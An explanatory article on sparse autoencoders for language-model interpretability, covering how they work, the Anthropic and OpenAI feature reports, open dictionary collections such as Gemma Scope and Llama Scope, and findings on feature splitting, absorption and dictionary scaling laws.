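# Open-model replications of feature findings first reported in proprietary language models

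## The original reports and the open dictionaries used to test them

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers, and people can learn almost nothing by looking at them directly. Since 2023, researchers have used a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to split these lists into parts that people can often name, such as one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to Arabic script. The best-known results came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the largest of them concern Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, whose inner workings only their makers can examine. Outsiders cannot repeat those experiments, but they can look for the same phenomena in open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Several groups have published large collections of sparse autoencoders for these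 models, so others don't have to pay the considerable cost of training their own.

### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, each token is represented by a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers called activations. Claude, GPT-4, Gemma and Llama are all transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through this total, so it is a natural place to look for what the model represents.

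A single number, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Any one passage of text involves only a few of the concepts, so their directions seldom interfere with each other. If this hypothesis is right, the network does contain the concepts, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons and that nobody knows in advance.

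### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a way of guessing those directions. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and returns one number for each latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

E is a matrix with one row per latent, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents that remain:

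x̂ = D f + c

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, one per latent, and c is a constant vector. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over billions of tokens to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent values multiplied by a coefficient λ, and it pushes most of those values to zero.

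This invented example illustrates the mechanism with an activation of four entries, x = (1, 4, 1, 1), and a dictionary of eight latents. Each row of E equals the corresponding latent's direction, every offset is −1.5, and the constant c is omitted.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | After the offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
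| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |

Only latents 2 and 5 are active. The decoder adds 2.5 times the direction of latent 2 to 2 times the direction of latent 5 and gets (1, 3.5, 1, 1). That misses x by 0.5 in one entry, for a squared error of 0.25. With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.15. Latents 1 to 4 could have rebuilt x exactly, at values 1, 4, 1 and 1, but the penalty alone would then have been 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The two-part account therefore does better on the training objective than the exact four-part one. The table also shows a drawback of superposition. Eight directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions, so latent 6 has a match of 1.5 with x even though, on the two-part account,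 its concept is absent. The offset removes this interference, but it also lowers latent 2 below the value of 3 that would have rebuilt x exactly.

Three versions of the encoder recur in the literature. The version described above uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. It penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. If latent 6 had ended at 0.1 in the example, plain ReLU would have kept it, while TopK with k = 2 or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 would have set it to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) partly because the L1 penalty shrinks every active value towards zero, including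 values that ought to be large.

Anthropic's papers call each learned unit a feature. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a latent and keeps "feature" for the concept that the model itself supposedly represents. "Latent" is the safer term because researchers dispute whether a given latent captures a feature. Bricken and colleagues were themselves agnostic about whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or features are only a convenient description after the fact.

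### How to tell whether a dictionary is any good

Nearly every published dictionary comes with two numbers, L0 and loss increase. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; in the example it would be 2 if every token behaved like x. Loss increase is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations at one point and the computation continues from there. A good dictionary has low values for both, but lowering one tends to raise the other.

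Authors often report the same damage as a percentage of loss recovered. This can make a dictionary look better than it is, because the usual baseline is the model's very poor performance with the activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% by this measure with their largest GPT-4 dictionary. They preferred a harsher comparison, in which GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

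Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, needs even more careful interpretation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a handful of enormous activation values put most of the variance in many models along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well scores highly even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. If a share w of the variance lies along that direction and the error there is negligible, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is the reported unexplained fraction divided by (1 − w). The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The effect is smaller in published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction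 of the remaining variance is about 2.1 times the reported fraction, and normalising the activations reduces the effect considerably in several others. Still, comparing two dictionaries across different models on explained variance alone is nearly useless.

### The three reports

Anthropic published the first of the reports, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. The report covers a deliberately tiny transformer, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on The Pile, a public text collection. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the MLP activations, with widths (numbers of latents) from 512 to 131,072, and studied in detail one run with 4,096 latents, which they named A/1. They chose the autoencoder over stronger mathematical methods because a method that is too powerful might recover structure from the activations that the model itself cannot use. The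 report is detailed and includes browsable pages for the latents of 90 dictionaries, but the transformer was Anthropic's own.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. (Anthropic posted the paper to arXiv only in May 2026, so it can look newer than it is.) They used the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were then using, and took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Fewer than 300 latents were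 active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

The Sonnet paper says openly that it omits some details for safety and competitive reasons. It does not give the size of the model, leaves the units off certain plots, and uses a simplified tokenizer. Without the model's size, specifically the length of its residual-stream vector, outsiders cannot work out how many latents the dictionary had per dimension, a ratio that would help them build a comparable dictionary for Llama or Gemma.

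OpenAI's report followed in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They did much of the same work at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model from 2019. According to a footnote, every result in the paper either looked qualitatively similar on both kinds of model or came from only one of them. OpenAI released the code, a full set of GPT-2 dictionaries, and a viewer for browsing latents from both models. It did not release GPT-4 or the weights of the GPT-4 dictionary, so anyone can see which texts activate a displayed GPT-4 latent, but nobody outside OpenAI can test that latent on a new sentence.

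The companies differ in how much of their work used proprietary models. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once corrected a writer who had described DeepMind's work as proprietary. He pointed out that DeepMind's dictionaries are for the open Gemma models and that OpenAI did most of its work on GPT-2, using GPT-4 only for the large-scale experiment, while all the Anthropic work he knew of used proprietary models. He also said that DeepMind's work was not fully open source, because the company could not release the training text and had not released the training code.

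### The open dictionaries

The Gemma Scope collection made the search practical. Lieberum and colleagues criticized earlier work on modern models for mostly covering a single layer, often of a model nobody else could use. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (sizes in billions of weights) and on three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. Most come at several levels of sparsity, so counting every version gives more than 2,000 published autoencoders. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. For one middle layer in each of the 2B and 9B models, there are dictionaries at every doubling of width from about 16,000 to a million, which lets researchers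 track what happens to a latent as its dictionary grows.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. The collection has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths. At one of the four positions, the dictionaries are transcoders, relatives of the autoencoder that predict the MLP's output from its input. The group, mainly from Fudan University, trained with TopK and then converted the dictionaries to JumpReLU form, so that a latent is active whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold, however strong the other latents are. They trained on SlimPajama, which is public, unlike the training text for the Gemma collections.

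Google DeepMind announced and released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The accompanying technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The team also trained transcoders throughout the models, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers at once. For each model, they repeated a few training runs from different random starts. Every dictionary also has a version adapted to the chat-tuned model, which brings the collection closer to Claude 3 Sonnet than the first Gemma Scope, which mostly covers models before chat training. The training penalty now steers L0 towards a chosen target, and an additional penalty deliberately suppresses latents that fire very often, which affects any count of such latents in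 these dictionaries.

The DeepMind team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized" fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, but other groups have continued to work on them. The largest release of 2026 to date is *Qwen-Scope*, in which Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) published TopK dictionaries for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion weights. The team trained them on in-house text and discarded activations of extreme size. Another Alibaba group, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries on chat-tuned Qwen3 models using the public FineWeb-Edu text, but they only promise to release the weights in the coming months. Their measurements support the warning about explained variance, since raising L0 hardly changed it but generally improved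 the model's predictions with the dictionary inserted. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, also lists some for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, mostly made by individual researchers. The company Goodfire released dictionaries for a larger Llama model earlier, which Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) announced in January 2025 in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

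The comparison below is based on one that He and colleagues made for Llama Scope. It corrects the Gemma Scope entry using the Gemma Scope paper and adds the other collections.

| Dictionaries | Model | Layers | Widths | Training text | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic one-layer transformer (closed) | The only layer, MLP activations | 512 to 131,072 | The Pile (public) | ReLU |
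| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | Middle layer, residual stream | 1M, 4M, 34M | Not public | ReLU |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 (closed) | Five-sixths of the way in, residual stream | 128K, 1M, 16M | Not public | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B (open) | All; three in the 27B | 16K to 1M, the widest at a few layers only | Like Gemma 1's pretraining text (not public) | JumpReLU |
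| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B (open) | All 32 | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama (public) | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B (open) | All | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | Like Gemma 3's pretraining text (not public); chat data for the tuned versions | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (open) | All, residual stream | 32K to 128K | In-house pretraining text (not public) | TopK |

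The widest open dictionaries in the table have about a million latents, roughly the size of the smallest Sonnet dictionary. A phenomenon that appears only at 16 or 34 million latents could therefore be real and still be absent from all of these open collections.

### Rerunning an experiment and looking elsewhere

"Replication" covers two different activities here. Rerunning an experiment means taking the same model, the same dictionary and the same inputs and checking that the same numbers come out. For the GPT-2 part of OpenAI's report this is possible, because the model, the code and the dictionaries are all public. For Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 it is not. There the only course is to seek the same phenomenon in another model, and when the outcome differs, the difference may lie in the model, the text, the recipe or the original claim. (How much a success or a failure in one model tells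 about another is a problem of its own.)

An early search of this kind differed from the original in several ways, any of which could explain a difference in results. Within months of Anthropic's one-layer report, Neel Nanda tried the method on gelu-1l, an open one-layer model, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He matched Anthropic's ratio of eight latents per neuron, but his model had 2,048 MLP neurons, four times as many as Anthropic's, and used GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. Its training text was four-fifths web pages and one-fifth Python code. The dictionary had 16,384 latents and was trained on 2 billion tokens, a quarter of Anthropic's number, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

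Nanda concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. He looked at the first eight latents, excluding those that almost never fired, and could make sense of six. One responds to headlines in title case; another responds to phrases like "and I" and makes "'ll" a more likely next token. He said he had not studied this rigorously, and eight latents is a small sample. The reconstruction recovered 92% of the loss relative to zeroing the layer. Replacing the activations with their average recovers 25%, so relative to that baseline, the reconstruction recovered about 89%, which is still good.

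One result differed considerably from Anthropic's. About 60% of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand, whereas Anthropic had reported 7% in such a cluster and another 4% that never fired. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and a second dictionary trained from a different random start had almost the same direction. Nanda could not work out what it meant. When he barred a new dictionary from using it, another cluster of rare latents formed around a different direction.

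The ultra-rare latents had several possible causes. He had used a cruder method than Anthropic for resetting latents that stop firing, and a bug meant that the lengths of his decoder directions were not held fixed. A reader of the post proposed that the rare latents were still dying, since a latent is updated only when it fires and so dies more and more slowly. A follow-up on a two-layer model with the same settings produced truly dead latents and few ultra-rare ones. But that run also used the MLP's output instead of its internal activations, so it did not show which change was responsible.

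## Feature splitting as dictionaries grow

When researchers train a narrow dictionary and a wide one on the same activations, one latent in the narrow dictionary often corresponds to several latents in the wide one, each with a more specific meaning. This is called feature splitting. Anthropic reported it in its one-layer model and again in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers have since found splitting in open models too, but other findings in those models make it hard to maintain the simplest interpretation, that a bigger dictionary shows the same concepts in finer detail.

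### The original examples

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in their report on a one-layer model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, later discussed one of their examples, a latent that fires on base64, which encodes binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents cover the same material, one firing on the letters, another on the digits, and a third on stretches that encode ordinary ASCII text. Similarly, small dictionaries have latents for mathematical text in general, and larger ones have latents for particular kinds of it.

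In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent in a dictionary of 1 million latents splits into two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. They traced such families using the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The latents produced by a split lie close to the original direction and have related meanings.

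Splitting does not explain all the new latents in Sonnet's larger dictionaries. Near the San Francisco latents, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes. The 1-million dictionary has no such group, and its nearest latents are unrelated to earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues linked such gaps to how often a concept occurs in text. They checked 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary becomes more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency reaches a level slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such latents.

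They also cautioned that a missing latent is weak evidence that a dictionary lacks the information. A dictionary without a New York City latent, for example, can still represent the city by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with a latent for places in New York state.

### Looking for the pattern in Llama and Gemma

Llama Scope includes a small comparison of this kind at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. It starts from one latent in a 32K dictionary that fires on historical events that greatly harmed humanity. It collects the six most similar latents from each of two 32K dictionaries, one trained with TopK and one with plain ReLU, and the 24 most similar from a 128K TopK dictionary. GPT-4o describes each of these 36 latents from the texts that activate that latent most. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar harms. On a two-dimensional map of the latents'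 directions, those about large wars sit together, and climate change, pandemics and financial crises have regions of their own.

Every latent has a nearest neighbour, even in a random dictionary, so the similarities need a baseline. He et al. placed 131,072 random directions in a space with Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and the closest pair had a similarity of only 0.10. Even the most distant latents in their group of 36 had a similarity of 0.28, so the neighbourhood reflects real structure rather than chance. It also doesn't depend much on whether the autoencoder uses TopK or ReLU, since latents from the two types were thoroughly mixed on the map.

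The wide dictionary had a latent that fires only on Brexit. Its closest counterpart in the 32K dictionaries was a latent for historical movements in general. He et al. concluded that wider dictionaries can learn entirely new features, and not only frequent combinations of old ones, but one latent in one neighbourhood is weak evidence for this. Splitting would also produce a general latent in the narrow dictionary and a specific one near it in the wide dictionary. The narrow dictionary could also represent Brexit with a combination of latents, say for Britain, the European Union and referendums, even without a single close counterpart. The result is consistent with Sonnet's earthquake result but does little to confirm it.

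Gemma Scope's series of doubling widths suits this question better, but the amount of training data varies with width, which can make comparisons misleading. Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and all those in between on 8 billion. A comparison of 32K with 524K therefore holds the amount of training fixed, but one that starts at 16K also reflects a difference in training length.

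Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used a different method to find splitting in Gemma 2 2B. They chose a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, does this well. They then measured the F1 score of a classifier that could use only the best latent, only the best two, and so on. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases identified).

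For the letter L in one 16K dictionary at layer 0, allowing a second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each one after that added less than 0.01. One of the two useful latents was for lowercase l and the other was for capital L. For the letter N, a second latent made almost no difference. Splits of this kind do no harm, because both halves are easy to find and a researcher can add them together. The method detects a concept spread over several latents of one dictionary, whereas Anthropic followed one latent from a narrow dictionary to a wide one.

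### The latent that stays off for "short"

Only some of the shortfalls on the letter task came from clean feature splits. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, so the next token should be that word's first letter. They recorded the activations at the new word and looked for latents aligned with the probe.

In a layer-3 dictionary with 16K latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, and its strongest examples fit that label. Yet it does not fire on "short", even though the activations contain the information: the probe classifies the word correctly, and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires instead.

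Latent 1085 carries the missing information about the letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

To test whether the similarity of 0.12 affects Gemma's behavior or is just a coincidence, Chanin and colleagues set the active latents to zero one at a time and measured how far Gemma's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. When they removed only the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the later layers use the S component of the "short" latent to identify that the word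 begins with S.

They named this "feature absorption". Unlike in an ordinary split, the general latent remains in the dictionary with its plausible label, but it has exceptions that nobody would guess from looking at it.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption follows from the training objective, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction p and "short" as a direction s, perpendicular to p, both of length 1. Whenever s is present, p is present too, because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues consider dictionaries with two latents, A and B, and a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

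- A has encoder direction p − δs and decoder direction p.
- B has encoder direction s and decoder direction s + δp.

At δ = 0 each latent stands for one concept. At δ = 1 absorption is complete.

| Input | Value of A | Value of B | Reconstruction | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (some other S word) | 1 | 0 | p | 1 |
| p + s ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + (s + δp) = p + s | 2 − δ |

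The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so the squared error doesn't depend on δ, but the sparsity penalty does. If "short" has probability q and the other S words have probability r, the average sum of latent values is q(2 − δ) + r, which falls steadily as δ rises. Training therefore favours full absorption, where one latent fires on "short" instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues checked this with artificial data containing four concepts and an autoencoder with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of the inputs, occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. By the formula, absorption lowers the average sum for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25. The autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. The latent for the general concept fired only when the specific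 one was absent, and the decoder direction for the specific concept became a mixture of both.

Real concepts are messier than this, and messier data produces partial absorption, in which a latent fires more weakly but doesn't go silent. This is harder to notice. When the strength of the general concept varied a little from input to input, its latent fired at 0.22 when it should have fired at 1. In another run, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

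The argument doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. TopK has no penalty, but representing "short" with one latent instead of two frees one of the k places for another concept. A variant of TopK produced clear absorption in a toy model with 12 concepts. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries are trained with a penalty for each active latent, and full absorption reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

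The weighting by decoder length in the Sonnet dictionaries reduces the benefit of absorption, because s + δp is longer than s. The weighted sum for "short" becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 at full absorption instead of to 1. The sum still decreases as δ increases, so the training objective for those dictionaries rewarded absorption too.

### How absorption changes with width

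To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues took the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the letter's latents. They counted a word as absorbed if removing one latent hurts Gemma's answer far more than removing any other, and if that latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

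This count is conservative because it leaves out latents that fire weakly and cases in which two latents share the absorbed direction. It works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has already moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers, so changes at the original word have almost no effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, hundreds in all. In Gemma Scope, the rate is higher in the 65K dictionaries than in the 16K ones, and higher in sparser dictionaries than in denser ones. It varies widely from letter to letter and shows no obvious pattern by layer. The researchers also trained their own dictionaries on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using an L1 penalty for both models and also TopK for Llama. Absorption appeared in these too, so it isn't specific to Gemma or JumpReLU.

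General latents in wider dictionaries fail to fire on more of the examples they should cover, which counts against the microscope analogy. If a wider dictionary only added resolution, its general latents should be at least as reliable as those of a narrow one. Chanin and colleagues also tried to make Gemma name the wrong first letter of a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with the 16K dictionaries than with the 65K ones.

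Changing the sparsity doesn't remove the problem. At a low L0, letter latents are usually right when they fire but miss many words. As L0 rises, they catch more words but also fire wrongly more often. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. No dictionary matched the plain probe at any setting.

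Spelling is probably close to the worst case for absorption. A word determines its first letter with certainty, and these dictionaries have many latents for single words, so the general concept always has a more specific one that can absorb it. A concept such as deception lacks this strict hierarchy. The toy result with 95% co-occurrence suggests that looser hierarchies still cause some absorption, but the rates from the letter task shouldn't be applied to abstract concepts.

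### Counting the new latents

Absorption concerns concepts that both dictionaries contain, but in the earthquake and Brexit cases the narrow dictionary seems to lack the concept. Leask and colleagues devised a method called stitching to count such concepts. They add a latent from a wide dictionary to the sum that forms a narrow dictionary's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent added information that the narrow dictionary had missed, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the narrow dictionary.

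Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues classified them by cosine similarity, after checking that similarity predicts the effect on the error reasonably well. In GPT-2 small, they trained eight dictionaries at layer 8, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and counted a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7.

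Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel, and the other 879 resembled latents in the narrowest, which has 768. Adding only the novel latents to the narrowest dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%. A different random start doesn't explain why so many latents were novel, since 94% of latents have a match between dictionaries of equal width.

One novel latent in the wider dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the narrow dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent fires than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider dictionary. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents.

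Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16K and 32K latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Again, some latents in the wider dictionary reduced the error and others duplicated existing ones. However, the researchers had to lower the threshold between the two groups from 0.7 to 0.4. The share of latents that counts as new depends on this threshold, which they set by inspection for each model, so 43% is best read as "a large minority". Even so, this evidence supports Sonnet's earthquake result much more strongly than the single Brexit latent does.

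Some reconstruction latents followed the pattern that splitting predicts, with one broad latent in the narrow dictionary and several specific ones in the wide dictionary. Unexpectedly, others were each close to several latents in the narrow dictionary, so they can't be pieces of a single broader concept and seem to be combinations.

Sparsity also explains why larger dictionaries learn latents for combinations of features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents could have one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A dictionary with nine latents could instead have one for each pairing, so a blue square would activate only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

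### Taking latents apart

If latents in wide dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE has 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and reconstructs each direction from about four of them.

Many of the decompositions are easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test this more broadly, GPT-4o-mini used the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared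 with 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 latents. A wide dictionary's latents therefore decompose into roughly the same parts that a much narrower dictionary learns on its own. Templeton and colleagues made a similar point about New York City, but here the combining happens inside a single latent of the wide dictionary.

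The decomposition is approximate. It explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% could include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The result also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes only with the parts, since a direction specific to Einstein would be useful for recalling facts about him. But it does undermine the hope, which goes back to the one-layer report, that a large enough dictionary might recover the model's "true features", one latent for each, because latents in the narrow dictionaries miss some information and many latents in the wide ones can be broken down further.

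Leask and colleagues advise testing different dictionary widths for each task. When they classified text in eight datasets using the best single latent from each GPT-2 dictionary, the best width varied by dataset. On a test of removing one concept while leaving others intact, scores tended to fall as the dictionaries grew, though not at every step. They studied only two models, with dictionaries far smaller than Sonnet's, so the extent of composition at 34 million latents is unknown.

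### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

Because absorption comes from the training objective, the obvious remedy is to change that objective. Chanin and colleagues suggested penalties that respect a hierarchy among latents, as well as further work on meta-SAEs. They also thought absorption might help reveal which specific concepts fall under which general ones, because an absorbing latent has an encoder direction for the specific concept and a decoder direction that mixes in the general one.

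The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka dictionary, which Bart Bussmann and others proposed in 2025 and Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2. Training orders the latents and requires a first group, for example the first few thousand, to reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own. It then requires the same of a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and leaves the details to the later ones.

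The two-latent example shows why this discourages absorption. If latent A is in the inner group and latent B is outside it, the inner group must approximate p + s on "short" with A alone. A produces (1 − δ)p, so the squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption therefore adds δ² to the loss on this input but still reduces the sparsity penalty by λδ, where λ is the penalty's coefficient. The net change, δ² − λδ, is smallest at δ = λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the best δ is 0.1 instead of 1, and latent A fires at 0.9 on "short" instead of staying off.

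A little absorption remains even in this ideal case. The protection also disappears if the general and the specific latent are in the same group, because training then never requires the general one to contribute to a reconstruction without the specific one available. Another drawback is that a dictionary trained on several reconstruction targets can't fit the full one better than a dictionary trained on that target alone.

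The pattern Anthropic reported has replicated well. Splitting appears in GPT-2 and Gemma, with a suggestive case in Llama, and wider open dictionaries also contain concepts that narrower ones lack, as Sonnet's did. The idea that splitting is a harmless gain in resolution has not held up, which affects how to interpret Sonnet's eleven San Francisco latents. Templeton and colleagues tested individual latents against text by checking whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Absorption shows up only in the reverse test, which checks whether the latent fires when the concept is present. A San Francisco latent could pass the first test and still miss many mentions of the city.

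## Scaling laws for dictionary size

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately, and the improvement is regular enough that a simple formula, called a scaling law, can describe it. Anthropic and OpenAI both fitted scaling laws to their dictionaries. Anthropic also found a regular relationship between the number of latents and how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent. The two relationships are distinct, because reconstruction can improve without the dictionary gaining any new concepts, for example when the extra latents only combine old ones.

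Most of the laws below are power laws of the form loss = c × n^(−a), so each doubling of n multiplies the loss by 2^(−a). A doubling cuts the loss by 29% when a is 0.5, but by only 7% when a is 0.1.

### How Anthropic divided its compute

The compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed compute budget, a wider dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations of the two on Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for the lowest training loss (squared error plus the L1 penalty) at each budget.

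The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and number of steps also rose as power laws, with width rising somewhat faster. With hypothetical exponents of 0.55 for width and 0.45 for steps, ten times the compute would be best used to train about 3.5 times as many latents for 2.8 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues warned that the balance might change with more compute. They used the analysis to choose the number of training steps for the dictionary of 34 million latents.

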